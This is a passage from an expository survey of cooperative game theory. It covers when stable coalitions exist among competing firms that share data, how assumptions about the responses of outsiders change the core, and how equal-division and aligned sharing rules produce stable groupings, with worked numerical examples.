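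The assumption that a firm without partners has no customers makes the problem look worse than it usually would be. Tang and colleagues also give a general version of the formula, which allows any weight for a firm that has received data from a given number of others. If a firm's own data count as much as a rival's, then among three firms, a firm has weight 1 with no partners and 2 with one partner. The factor falls from 1.5 to 3 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1) = 1.2 but stays above 1.

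Tang and colleagues blame the instability on unequal deals and prove that a core exists if every coalition must divide its revenue equally among its members.

### Can firms find the stable exchange?

Where a stable exchange exists, firms still have to find it. The procedure behind the existence proof compares all candidate coalitions, and their number can double with each additional firm. Tang and colleagues showed that finding S\* is APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best one.

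They showed this for firms in a network where each firm benefits only from the data of the firms it is linked to. On suitably built networks, finding S\* means finding the smallest set of points that touches every link, a problem known to be APX-hard. The result concerns only the coalition used in the proof, so other stable exchanges may be easier to find.

Tang and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut they call the peeling algorithm. It starts with all the firms and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest accuracy. At each stage it checks whether the remaining firms would beat the best coalition that the removed firms could form. It returns the smallest group that passes.

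They tested the algorithm on a well-known dataset of California house prices, with 20,640 records and eight features such as income, house age and location. They divided the features into three groups and gave each group to four imaginary firms, each with different records. To predict house prices well, a firm needed data from all three groups, and its scarcest type of data limited its accuracy. The algorithm found a core-stable exchange in all 30 trials with these 12 firms. In 200 further trials with randomly generated values for the usefulness of each type of data, it found one in 89%. The algorithm took less than 0.015 seconds even with 30 firms.

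All of these trials assumed that customers always choose the most accurate firm, a case in which the theorem guarantees that a stable exchange exists. The success rates therefore measure how often the shortcut finds one, and in the 11% of trials that failed, it missed one. The house-price data made the accuracy figures more realistic, but no actual firms negotiated. For customers who respond gradually, the researchers measured only how far full exchange was from stable. As in the theory, the required β rose as customers became more sensitive to accuracy.

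### Firms that must pool everything

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, also studied customers who respond gradually, but found that a stable arrangement always exists. Their example is taxi companies that pool trip data to schedule drivers more cheaply. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and more data reduce its cost per unit, with diminishing returns. A firm with higher costs sells less but stays in the market.

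The analysis begins with two firms that either pool all their data or share nothing. A firm gains from pooling only if its rival contributes enough. If the products are identical and the part of the cost that data can reduce is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the rival must hold at least 41% of the combined data. The threshold is lower if the products are less similar, because the firms then take fewer customers from each other. A harder prediction task also lowers it, because additional data remain useful even to a firm that already has a lot. In simulations with three or four firms, in which the firm with the most data proposed coalitions first, less similar products and harder prediction tasks also led to larger coalitions.

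Tsoy and Konstantinov also define a core for any number of firms, under worst-case expectations about how the other firms regroup. To find a stable grouping, they rank the firms by how much data they have and consider splitting them into two coalitions, with the top firm against the rest, the top two against the rest, and so on. The split that gives the top firm its highest profit is always in the core.

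The proof relies on every coalition pooling all its data, which gives its members the same costs and so the same profit. Suppose a firm in the top coalition considers leaving with some others. The same number of firms taken from the top of the ranking would have at least as much data as this new group, and the chosen division is already at least as profitable as one in which those top firms form a coalition. A coalition drawn entirely from the lower group would have no more data than the lower group already has, and its rivals would have at least as much as before. In either case, at least one member has no reason to leave.

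This assumption accounts for the difference from Tang and colleagues' result. If their three identical firms could only pool all their data or none, and customers still responded gradually, A and B would again have half the market each. C could offer A only another equal partnership, which would also give A half, so A would stay. The pair would be core-stable even though the market had not changed.

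The reverse test gives the opposite result. Suppose three identical firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's market sell the same good at a price of 1 minus total output. Each firm's unit cost is 0.08 + 0.12/*m*, where *m* is the number of firms whose data it has, including itself. A firm's profit is the square of its output, so a firm that sells more earns more.

| Arrangement | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
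|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All three pool everything | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A and B pool everything | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| C gives A all its data for a fifth of A's | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If firms must pool all their data, the partnership between A and B is stable because C can offer neither of them more than 0.23. But if firms can share only part of their data, C can give A all of its data in exchange for a fifth of A's, and both A and C gain.

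In this example, partial sharing empties the core. For the two firms with the lowest outputs in any exchange among the three, three times the larger output plus the smaller is at most 0.88. If these two firms leave and the firm with the smaller output gives the other all its data, the same sum is 0.92, however much data it receives in return. They can therefore always choose an amount of data to return that leaves both of them better off.

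Tsoy and Konstantinov did study partial sharing, but only between two firms. They found that the smaller firm gives the larger one all its data and gets only a fraction in return. If the larger firm has twice as much data and the products are nearly identical, it shares about 13%. Firms that can negotiate how much to share therefore have good reason to agree on unequal exchanges. Full pooling is more realistic if the partners train a single model together and all use it, as in federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving the underlying data.

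Tsoy and Konstantinov also warn that their core is very permissive. Suppose firm A has far more data than firm B, and B far more than firm C. A partnership between A and B is in the core, even though A would earn more if all three firms worked separately. A stays because B and C might pool their data if A left. But B would earn less with C than alone, so A has no reason to expect that response.

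## The view that stability depends on how outsiders respond

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's example, firm A stays in its partnership with B only as long as it expects B to team up with C if A leaves. Many theorists conclude from cases like this that an empty core may result from the assumption about how the other players respond when someone leaves, and that the same game may have a stable outcome under a different assumption.

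### Four response assumptions

The two oldest assumptions treat outsiders as opponents. Aumann introduced both in 1959, and Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, sets them out as formulas. Under the alpha assumption, a coalition S chooses its action first, and the outsiders then do whatever hurts it most:

v_α(S) = max over S's actions of (min over outsiders' actions of S's payoff)

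Under the beta assumption the outsiders move first, and S makes its best reply:

v_β(S) = min over outsiders' actions of (max over S's actions of S's payoff)

A coalition that moves after outsiders can do at least as well as one that moves first, so its beta worth is at least its alpha worth. Suppose a firm earns 1 if it uses the same technical standard as a hostile rival, and 0 otherwise. Its alpha worth is 0, because the rival moves second and can pick the other standard. When the rival moves first, the firm can copy its choice, so the firm's beta worth is 1.

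The other two assumptions concern how the outsiders group themselves. Under gamma they split into single players, and under delta they unite in one coalition. In both cases everyone acts in their own interest, so a coalition's worth is an entry in the partition function table.

Chander proves that a coalition's gamma worth is never below its beta worth, because a coalition facing outsiders who pursue their own profit can do at least as well as one facing outsiders who try to harm it. The same reasoning applies to its delta worth. Higher worths mean more coalitions block, so the alpha-core is the largest of the four and the beta-core comes next. How the gamma-core compares with the delta-core depends on the game.

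The names vary between papers. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz used gamma and delta in 1983, but Chander (2015) points out in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* that they defined them differently, considering only what happens when one member leaves one coalition. Isa Hafalir calls the gamma-core the s-core, for singletons, and the delta-core the m-core, for merging.

### Three firms choosing output

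The firms in Ray and Vohra's example choose how much to produce, as in a Cournot market. In simpler units, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. A coalition that produces *q* while its rivals produce *Q* earns *q*(1 − *Q* − *q*), which is highest at *q* = (1 − *Q*)/2. If *k* coalitions compete, each therefore produces 1/(*k* + 1) and earns 1/(*k* + 1)². A monopoly earns 1/4, two competitors earn 1/9 each, and three earn 1/16 each. These are the earlier profits of 36, 16 and 9 divided by 144.

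| Response assumption | Lone firm's worth | Pair's worth | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders flood the market (alpha and beta) | 0 | 0 | Every division of 1/4 with no negative payoffs |
| Outsiders split up (gamma) | 1/16 | 1/9 | Every division that gives each firm between 1/16 and 5/36 |
| Outsiders unite (delta) | 1/9 | 1/9 | Empty |

An equal split of the monopoly profit gives each firm 1/12, which is enough to keep it in the coalition under gamma but not under delta. Chander considers the alpha-core too large to be useful because it excludes almost nothing.

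The same pattern holds with more firms. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) show in *Cooperative oligopoly games* that the gamma-core is non-empty for any number of identical firms, and Chander extends this to firms with different costs. Under delta, a lone firm expects a profit of 1/9 however many firms there are, while an equal share of the monopoly profit shrinks as the number of firms grows. The delta-core is therefore empty with three or more firms.

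Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, ask whether some smaller cartel might be stable instead. They assume that the firms a coalition leaves behind stay grouped as they were, and find no stable grouping. With three firms, for example, separate firms earn 3/16 in total, and a pair and a lone firm earn 2/9. Both totals are less than the 1/4 that all three earn as one cartel, so the firms gain by merging. But once they have merged, a firm can gain by leaving.

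### Why the sign of the externality matters

When externalities are positive, as in the Cournot market, a departing coalition does best if outsiders stay united and worst if they act separately, so the worst-case assumption amounts to gamma. When externalities are negative, the order is reversed and the worst-case assumption amounts to delta.

The sizes of the two cores reverse as well. Chander proves that the gamma-core contains the delta-core if externalities are positive, and that the delta-core contains the gamma-core if they are negative. Two of Chander's three-player games show how large the difference can be:

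| | Game with positive externalities | Game with negative externalities |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 24 | 15 |
| A pair | 12, 13 or 14 | 9 |
| A lone player facing a pair | 9 | 1 |
| Lone players, all separate | 1 each | 2, 2 and 9 |
| Gamma-core | Contains (7.5, 8, 8.5) | Empty |
| Delta-core | Empty | Contains (5, 5, 5) |

In the positive game, a player who expects the other two to stay together demands 9, while one who expects them to split up demands only 1. Three demands of 9 total 27, which is more than the 24 available.

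In the negative game, the third player earns 9 if everyone is separate but only 1 against a pair. Under gamma, this player expects the other two to separate if it leaves, so it demands 9. The other two also demand 9 as a pair, bringing the total to 18 when only 15 is available. Under delta, the third player expects the other two to stay together, which would leave it with 1, so it accepts 5.

So the gamma-core, which rescues the Cournot cartel, is the harder of the two tests for firms that hurt outsiders when they cooperate.

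To avoid assuming any particular response, Chander also proposes the "strong-core", which makes no prediction about which grouping will form. A division of the gains belongs to the strong-core if it passes two tests. First, each player must receive at least what they would earn with everyone separate. Second, in every other grouping short of full cooperation, at least one coalition of two or more players must earn no more than the division already gives it, so that it has no reason to go along with the change. Under negative externalities, however, the strong-core is identical to the gamma-core, so it does not make stability easier to achieve for firms that harm outsiders.

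### Paying for cleaner air

The gamma assumption became influential through a 1997 paper on pollution by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens. Countries benefit from each other's emission cuts, so each is tempted to let others do the cutting. Chander and Tulkens found transfers under which no group of countries would leave the agreement if it expected the rest to stop cooperating with one another.

To see how the transfers work, suppose that cutting emissions by *a* units costs a country *a*². Each unit cut by any country is worth 2 to country A, 2 to B and 8 to C.

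A country acting alone cuts until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. A and B cut 1 unit each and C cuts 4, for net benefits of 11, 11 and 32. Together, the three value each unit at 12, so they should cut 6 units each. The total net benefit then doubles from 54 to 108, but C gets all of it, because A and B each have benefits of 36 and costs of 36.

Chander and Tulkens' transfers compensate each country for its extra costs, and then divide the total extra cost in proportion to how much each country values a further cut. If *c*ᵢ is country *i*'s extra cost and *d*ᵢ is the value it places on one more unit, it receives:

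*T*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − (*d*ᵢ / sum of all *d*) × (sum of all *c*)

The extra costs are 35 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C, a total of 90. A and B each owe a sixth of this, or 15, and C owes the remaining 60. A and B therefore receive 20 each and C pays 40, so the final net benefits are 20 for A, 20 for B and 68 for C.

Under the gamma assumption, no country or pair would leave. A and C could earn 60 as a pair if B went back to cutting 1 unit, but they already have 88. A and B could earn 24 as a pair, which is less than the 40 they already have. Chander and Tulkens proved that this result holds generally when damage rises in proportion to pollution, and in some other cases.

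The same transfers fail if A expects B and C to keep cooperating without it. A would cut only 1 unit, benefit from the 10 units that B and C cut together, and earn 21 instead of 20. With three countries, different transfers solve the problem, for instance by leaving A and B with 22 each and C with 64. With four countries that each value a unit at 2, no transfers work, because full cooperation gives an average of 16 per country, while a country that leaves earns 19 if the other three keep cooperating.

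These are positive externalities, so gamma is the most discouraging grouping a departing country could expect. That the transfers succeed here is therefore not evidence that similar transfers would work among competitors, for whom gamma is the most encouraging grouping.

Hafalir gave a more general condition for a non-empty gamma-core in 2007, by extending the idea of convexity to games with externalities. For any two coalitions S and T, convexity requires:

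V(S∪T) + V(S∩T) ≥ V(S) + V(T)

S∪T contains everyone in either coalition, and S∩T contains everyone in both. Each worth is calculated assuming that any players left over from S or from T form groups of their own, and that the grouping of everyone else stays the same.

To see why this is enough, suppose that S and T each have exactly one member the other lacks, and that all other players are separate. The condition then means that a new member adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one contained in it. If the players join one at a time, in any order, and each receives what they add to the group, no coalition can improve on the resulting division under gamma.

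Convexity is a much stronger condition than stability requires. For the data-pooling firms of the earlier examples, a second firm adds 46 to a lone firm's 30, so convexity requires the third firm to add at least 46 as well. The three would then have to earn at least 122 together, although 114 is enough for a non-empty core. The Cournot market has a non-empty gamma-core but also fails convexity, because two firms earn 1/8 in total separately and only 1/9 as a pair.

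### Would outsiders really split up?

The usual objection to gamma is that players who were cooperating have no obvious reason to stop because another player has left. In the three-firm Cournot market they do, because the two remaining firms earn more separately than as a pair. This depends on the small number of firms. If one of six firms leaves, the remaining five earn a total of about 0.102 separately and 0.111 together.

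Chander offers a more general defence, based on a game that the players may repeat indefinitely. Each round starts with everyone separate. The players announce whether they want to cooperate. Those who say yes form a coalition, which they can then keep or dissolve. If everyone ends up separate, another round begins.

Suppose that three players would divide the grand coalition's worth according to the gamma-core, and that each member of a pair would get less than in the grand coalition. If one player refuses to join, the other two do better by dissolving their pair and waiting for a round in which everybody cooperates. A player therefore cannot free-ride on the others' cooperation, and Chander concludes that the grand coalition will form.

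The argument assumes that players lose nothing by waiting and can reverse a refusal. Eric Maskin had reached the opposite conclusion in 2003 by letting players commit themselves. His game is almost the same as the positive game in the table above, except that players earn nothing if all three stay separate. Suppose A refuses for good to join B. The two then compete for C. A can earn 9 by staying out, so A would pay C at most 4 of the 13 they could earn together. B outbids A by paying C slightly more than 4, and keeps about 10 of the 14 that B and C earn, while A gets 9. To form the grand coalition, A would have to pay B 10 and C 9, leaving only 5 out of 24. So A stays out and the players earn 23 in total instead of 24, even though the gamma-core is non-empty.

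The recursive core, which Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström developed in 2003 and László Kóczy in 2007, derives the response from the game itself. Kóczy, in *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, an early version, defines it by building up from small games to large ones:

1. A game with one player has an obvious core.
2. If a coalition leaves a larger game, the players left behind face a smaller game of their own. Its payoffs take account of the coalition that left.
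3. The departing coalition expects them to settle on an outcome in the core of that smaller game. If that core is empty, any response is possible.
4. The recursive core of the larger game contains the outcomes that no coalition would leave with these expectations.

The smaller game may have several stable outcomes, so Kóczy defines an optimistic and a pessimistic version. Both lie between the two traditional extremes, in which a coalition expects outsiders to form whichever possible grouping is best or worst for it.

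An eight-player example from Kóczy shows why this helps. Three players earn 1 by cooperating and nothing by staying apart, but if they stayed apart, the others could earn 100. Coalitions that always expect the best outcome would leave any agreement for a chance of that 100, so no outcome is stable. But the three would never choose to stay apart, and once the others recognise this, stable outcomes exist.

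In the three-firm Cournot market, the recursive core coincides with the gamma-core, because the two remaining firms would choose to separate. Among firms that gain by pooling data, the same reasoning often leads to the harsher response, because outsiders who can win back customers by pooling have a strong incentive to do so. The worst case may therefore also be the realistic one. The exceptions are firms like Tsoy and Konstantinov's B, whose available partner has too little data to be worth joining.

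### Expectations under uncertainty

Francis Bloch and Anne van den Nouweland proposed a common framework for all these assumptions in 2014. As Abe and Funaki describe it, an "expectation formation rule" takes a departing coalition, the partition function and the current grouping, and predicts the grouping that will follow. Gamma, delta, the best case and the worst case all ignore the current grouping, so they reduce the partition function to a single worth per coalition, to which the ordinary balancedness test applies. Under another rule, projection, the players left behind stay grouped as they were. When a coalition leaves the grand coalition, projection gives the same prediction as delta, because the remaining players were already together.

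A coalition may also be unsure how outsiders will respond. In the Cournot market, suppose a firm thinks that the other two will stay together with probability *p* if it leaves. Its expected profit from leaving is (1 − *p*)/16 + *p*/9, which exceeds its equal share of 1/12 if *p* is above 3/7. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when *p* is at most 3/7.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) assume that a coalition considers every possible partition of the outsiders equally likely and must choose its output before learning which one forms. With three firms, a firm that leaves the others therefore expects even odds that they will act together or separately, which is hopeful enough to make leaving attractive. The core is empty for three to ten firms and non-empty for eleven or more.

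With eleven firms, a lone firm expects 0.0226 from leaving and receives only slightly more, 0.0227, by staying. Its ten rivals could group themselves in 115,975 ways, and on average they form nearly five coalitions, so leaving means facing several competitors rather than one. Stability in large markets here comes from giving equal weight to every partition, including thousands that no firm would seriously expect.

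Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generalised the approach in 2026 to any game with identical players and externalities of a consistent sign. For positive externalities, they give two conditions under which a stable outcome exists. First, in a three-player game, a lone player must consider it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will unite. Second, whenever the number of players rises from *n* to *n* + 1, a coalition's expected worth must fall to at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of its previous value. The second condition already assumes much of the conclusion, because an equal share of a given total falls to exactly this fraction, so a coalition that would not leave the smaller game will not leave the larger one either.

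The justification given for these beliefs is that a larger number of outsiders will find it harder to unite. This makes sense for positive externalities, where divided outsiders discourage leaving. For negative externalities the conditions are mirrored. As the number of outsiders grows, stability requires a coalition to give more weight to the possibility that they unite, so the difficulty of coordination counts against stability.

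### Harm to outsiders under the worst case

One recent result seems to show that negative externalities are good for stability. Atay and Trudeau (2026), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, study problems in which players use up each other's options, such as slots on a machine or water in a river. They assume that a departing coalition chooses last, after outsiders have taken what suits them best, and show that the core is then never empty.

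Suppose three users each have a one-hour job for the same machine. Each hour until their job is finished costs A 3, B 2 and C 1. The cheapest order is A, B, C, which costs them 3, 4 and 3. Anyone who leaves the group has to wait until those who stay have finished. If A leaves, its cost rises to 9. If A and B leave together, their joint cost rises from 7 to 12. If B and C leave together, their joint cost stays at 7. So no group gains by leaving, even without side payments.

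The general proof is similar. Suppose the players carry out the most efficient plan and each keeps what they earn from it. If a coalition leaves, the outsiders choose first and earn at least as much as they did under the plan. The coalition cannot then earn more than before, because if it did, the combined total would exceed that of the most efficient plan.

This works because outsiders restrict what a coalition can do without changing what it earns from doing it, an assumption Atay and Trudeau state explicitly. A firm with better data violates this assumption by reducing the revenue its rivals earn from their existing products, so Atay and Trudeau's theorem does not cover the data market.

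An agreement can still be stable when firms compete for customers. Abe and Funaki consider five firms that compete on price. At price *p*, customers buy 12 − *p* units, all from the cheapest seller. Cooperation lowers costs, so a coalition of *s* firms can produce each unit for 6 − *s*. All five together earn 30.25, or 6.05 each. If four leave, they must keep their price at or below 5, the fifth firm's unit cost, and they earn 5.25 each. If three leave, they earn 2.67 each if the other two unite and 4.67 each if they do not. Smaller groups earn less, so the agreement is stable under both gamma and delta.

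A different cost schedule makes it unstable under both. If three firms together can produce at a unit cost of 2 but a pair only at 7, three firms that leave can charge 7 and earn 8.33 each. Whether the other two unite makes no difference, because the three would charge 7 anyway.

In some games, the assumption about how outsiders respond cannot affect whether a core exists. A coalition of all but one player, like a pair of the data-pooling firms, leaves a single outsider, so the coalition's worth is the same under gamma, delta, the recursive approach and any set of probabilities. Adding up the core inequalities for all *n* such coalitions, as in the garbage game, shows that with side payments a core can exist only if their worths add up to no more than (*n* − 1) × v(N). If they add up to more, the core is empty however outsiders would group. Abe and Funaki describe a contest in which the largest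 coalition takes the whole prize. Any *n* − 1 players can win it, so the worths add up to *n* prizes, which exceeds the limit of *n* − 1.

Tang and colleagues' market with three firms and gradually responding customers has an empty core for the same reason, since any pair of firms takes the whole market. The core is empty even under the worst-case assumption, which is the most favourable to stability. Kóczy notes that the recursive approach's cores are all subsets of the worst-case core, so they are also empty here.

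With more firms, the temptation to leave depends on how firms expect the others to respond. With 12 firms and linear weights, leaving multiplies each member's market share by at most 1.24 if the others go on sharing with each other. If departing firms expect the others to stop sharing, just two firms can expect to take the whole market, each increasing its share sixfold, from a twelfth to a half.

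## The case for dividing gains equally within each coalition

Restricting how a coalition may divide its earnings can produce a stable outcome even where no assumption about how outsiders respond can. The simplest such restriction is equal division, which gives every member the same amount.

Equal division can stabilise a pair among the three data-pooling firms, which earn 105 when all three work together. With free side payments, the firm left out of a pair could always outbid one of the partners. Under equal division, C can offer A only half of a pair's 76, or 38. A already gets that much with B, so A and B stay together. The outcome is stable, but the three firms earn 96 in total instead of 105.

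### The equal-division theorem

Tang and colleagues proved that equal division also produces a stable outcome in their data market when customers respond gradually to accuracy. The firms divide into coalitions, and each coalition pools its members' revenue and splits it equally. A coalition that leaves must do the same. Each member of a coalition S therefore earns this share of the market:

(total weight of S's members) / (|S| × total weight of all firms)

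Departing firms still expect the worst case. Let u(S) be what each member of S earns in that case if the members share everything among themselves. The following procedure finds a stable outcome:

1. Calculate u(S) for every coalition that the available firms could form.
2. Choose the coalition with the highest u(S). Its members share all their data with each other and are no longer available.
3. Repeat with the remaining firms until every firm has a place. Firms that already have a place still count as outsiders when calculating u(S).

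Now suppose that some coalition T considers leaving. Let *i* be the member of T that the procedure placed first, and let S be the coalition in which it placed *i*. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

*i*'s current payoff ≥ u(S) ≥ u(T) ≥ *i*'s payoff if T leaves

The first inequality holds because u(S) is what S earns when all the firms outside S share everything with each other. In the actual outcome, those firms share only within their own coalitions, so they are no more accurate than in that case, and S earns at least u(S).

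For the second, all of T's members were still available when the procedure chose S. It could have chosen T instead, so u(S) must be at least as high as u(T).

The third inequality concerns how much data T's members would share. T's revenue depends on its members' total weight relative to the outsiders', and nothing that happens inside T affects the outsiders' weight. T therefore earns the most if its members share everything, and any other exchange gives each member at most u(T).

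So *i* would gain nothing by leaving, and T cannot block the outcome. The argument doesn't depend on identical firms or a particular formula for accuracy.

Equal division also removes a firm's usual reason for holding back data from a partner, which is that sharing it strengthens a rival. If the two pool their revenue, the firm shares in whatever its partner wins from outsiders.

### Six identical firms

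Suppose that six identical firms have linear weights, so that each firm's weight is the amount of data it receives. In a coalition of *k* firms, each member has a weight of *k* − 1, and each outsider has a weight of 5 − *k*. This gives the following market shares:

| Firms in the coalition | Market share of each member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/14 (7.1%) |
| 3 | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| 4 | 3/14 (21.4%) |
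| 5 | 1/5 (20%) |
| 6 | 1/6 (16.7%) |

Four firms join first and earn 3/14 of the market each. With a fifth member they would capture the whole market, but each would get only 1/5, which is less than 3/14. The other two firms would earn nothing separately, so they form a pair and earn 1/14 each. Under full exchange, all six would have earned 1/6.

Under the same procedure, 12 firms form coalitions of eight and four. Each firm in the larger coalition earns 10.3% of the market, and each firm in the smaller one earns 4.4%. In very large markets, about 71% of firms form the larger coalition, and each of the others earns half of what it would under full exchange.

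In this market, equal division never stabilises full exchange among three or more identical firms. If all but one leave together, they have more data than the firm left behind, so each gets more than an equal share of a fixed total.

Worst-case expectations are reasonable in the following example, because the outsiders would choose the response that is worst for the departing firms. Suppose A, B, C and D form the larger coalition, and E and F the smaller one. If A, B and C dropped D, and D then stayed alone, the three would earn 1/4 each, up from 3/14. But D would have no customers, and E and F would have 1/8 of the market each. D, E and F could earn 1/6 each by sharing with one another, which would leave A, B and C with 1/6 each as well, less than they earn now.

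Under the gamma assumption, any two firms that leave expect to take half the market each. At most two firms can already have that much, so in a market of four or more, at least two others would gain by leaving. The core is then empty even if each coalition divides its gains equally.

### Why members have to agree

The method of setting aside the best coalition and repeating the process comes from a setting without externalities. In *Partnerships*, Farrell and Scotchmer (1988) studied people who form partnerships and divide the output equally. They proved that a stable grouping always exists and is unique except in special cases such as ties. Members of the partnership with the highest output per member can't do better elsewhere, so they have no reason to leave. The same is then true of the best partnership among the remaining people. Tang and colleagues' worst-case assumption gives each coalition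 a single value, which extends this reasoning to competitors.

Farrell and Scotchmer also found that equal division makes partnerships inefficiently small when people differ in ability. Suppose one lawyer earns 60 alone, another earns 20 alone, and they would earn 100 together. The first lawyer refuses an equal partnership because it would pay only 50, although both would gain if the first took 70 and the second took 30.

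Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez identified a more general condition in 2001, the top-coalition property. It requires every group of players to contain a coalition that all its members like at least as much as any other coalition they could form within the group. Setting aside such coalitions one at a time produces a stable outcome, however they divide their gains. The property fails in Song and colleagues' example of costly data sharing because A does best with B, B with C, and C with A, so no pair is the first choice of both its members.

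Equal division always satisfies the top-coalition property. So does dividing gains in proportion to fixed numbers, such as how many records each firm holds. If firm A has twice as many records as firm B, A earns twice as much as B in every coalition they both belong to, so they rank those coalitions in the same order. Tang and colleagues' proof also works for this rule if the procedure ranks coalitions by revenue per record instead of revenue per member.

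Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, showed that when coalitions' outputs can vary widely enough, a sharing rule guarantees a stable grouping for all possible outputs if and only if it is pairwise aligned. A rule is pairwise aligned if any two players always rank the coalitions containing both of them, apart from the grand coalition, in the same order.

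Equal division passes this test, and so does Nash bargaining, which chooses the shares that maximise the product of the members' utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails it. In the example below, that rule divides output in proportion to the utility each member would get from having all of it. The example comes from an earlier draft, Pycia (2010), and has two companies, X and Y, and two workers, 1 and 2. These four value money differently, so only equal division gives the members of a coalition equal shares. Shares are listed in the same order as the members in the column headings.

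| Sharing rule | X and 1 (output 27) | X and 2 (output 25) | Y, 1 and 2 (output 43) | Stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 13.5, 13.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | Y, 1 and 2 |
| Nash bargaining | 20.2, 6.7 | 12.5, 12.5 | 18.4, 6.1, 18.4 | X and 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 13.1, 13.9 | 13.9, 11.1 | 18.6, 13.0, 11.4 | None |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, worker 1 would leave Y for X, X would then replace worker 1 with worker 2, and worker 2 would leave X to join Y and worker 1. The rule fails the alignment test because X and worker 1 can disagree about whether X should also employ worker 2. If X and both workers could produce 39 together, X would earn 14.2 by employing both instead of 13.1 with worker 1 alone, but worker 1 would earn 13.9 as X's only employee instead of 13.4 alongside worker 2.

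Nash bargaining is stable even though it gives X three times as much as worker 1. Stability therefore requires members to agree on which coalitions are better, but it does not require equal shares. Nash bargaining also produces a worse outcome here, because worker 1 prefers 6.7 from X to 6.1 from Y. The coalition that would produce 43 therefore never forms, and total output is only 28. Y and worker 2 could easily afford to pay worker 1 more, but they cannot promise to do so under the rule. Pycia describes this as a form of hold-up.

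Pycia also found that, among rules that guarantee stability, more equal ones tend to make large coalitions more likely to be stable. Farrell and Scotchmer found that equal partnerships are too small, but they compared equal division with the most efficient outcome, not with other fixed rules, so the two findings are compatible.

In Pycia's model, players care only about their own coalition. Competing firms are also affected by other coalitions, but pairwise-aligned rules still guarantee stability if firms have worst-case expectations and each member's share rises with the coalition's revenue. This is because a coalition S never earns less than u(S), the revenue it expects in the worst case. A data market could therefore use Nash bargaining or fixed proportions instead of equal division.

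### Uneven alliances among identical firms

The split of identical firms into a coalition of four and a coalition of two resembles an earlier result in Bloch (1995), *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*. In Bloch's model, firms form associations that lower their costs, such as research joint ventures, and then compete for customers. Because the members of an association have the same costs, they earn the same profits, and equal division requires no payments between them. Bloch found that the associations are unequal in size and inefficient.

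The formulas in Belleflamme (1998), *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, help explain the pattern. Each additional member lowers the unit costs of everyone in the association by a fixed amount. With *n* identical firms, a firm's profit rises with this score:

(*n* + 1) × (size of its own association) − (sum of the squared sizes of all associations)

A larger association reduces each member's own costs, but it also makes the other members stronger competitors. With six firms, each member of an association of five has a score of 7 × 5 − 25 − 1 = 9. Each member of an association of four scores 8 if the other two firms unite, and each firm scores 6 if all six join. The five therefore do best by keeping the sixth firm out, which leaves it with a score of −19. If the excluded firms always form a single association, the best size for the larger one is about (3*n*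 + 1)/4, which in a large industry is roughly three quarters of the firms. This is close to the 71% in the data market with linear weights.

This depends on being able to refuse new members. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, modelled firms that can do so. One firm proposes a coalition, which forms if everyone invited accepts. Its members then stop bargaining and can neither leave nor admit anyone else, while the remaining firms keep negotiating.

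If any firm could join any association, the sixth firm would join the other five and raise its score from −19 to 6. Belleflamme reports that Bloch and Sang-Seung Yi found, in separate 1997 papers, that identical firms all end up in one association when membership is open. Bloch (2002), in *Coalitions and Networks in Industrial Organization*, also concludes that the size of such alliances depends on the membership rule.

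The same is true of the six firms that share data. If the coalition of four could not refuse new members, E would join and raise its market share from 1/14 to 1/5. F would then have no customers, so it would join too. No firm would leave on its own, because a firm without partners has no customers, and any coalition that left would have to admit the firms it had tried to exclude. In this example, equal division therefore leads to full exchange if membership is open, but to coalitions of four and two if members can exclude others.

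Open membership is less reliable when firms differ. Belleflamme considers four firms whose unit costs fall by 1, 3, 5 and 6 for each member of their association. The first firm stays out, because joining would lower its costs much less than its rivals'. If the second firm's costs fall by 2 per member instead of 3, no grouping is stable, even if firms can only switch associations one at a time. The first firm leaves the others, the second joins it, the third and fourth follow, and the first then leaves again.

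Open membership may also fail when outsiders benefit from cooperation. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* examines research whose results largely spread to non-members. In that case, the grand coalition rarely forms, whether membership is open or exclusive, because firms prefer to benefit from research that others pay for.

### The deals that equal division forbids

The main objection to the equal-division theorem is that it restricts coalitions that do not yet exist. A and B can agree to divide their own revenue equally, but this does not stop A from making a different agreement with C.

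With three identical firms and customers who respond gradually, the theorem's stable outcome is that A and B each take half the market. Equal division prevents C from offering A more than half. If C could offer A 60% and keep 40%, both would gain and the instability would return. The rule creates stability only by forbidding a deal that both A and C would prefer.

The excluded firms do not even need money to make such an offer. In the six-firm market, E and F could approach A and B and propose a coalition of four in which A and B receive everyone's data, while E and F receive only a third as much. A and B would have weights of 3, and E and F weights of 1. C and D, left to share with each other, would also have weights of 1. The weights add up to 10, so the market shares change as follows:

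| Firms | Under equal division | After the unequal deal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 21.4% each | 30% each |
| C and D | 21.4% each | 10% each |
| E and F | 7.1% each | 10% each |

All four members of the new coalition increase their market share by 40%. Starting from full exchange, no coalition can gain more than 29% for all its members. If firms can make unequal deals, the outcome of equal division is therefore easier to break up than full exchange.

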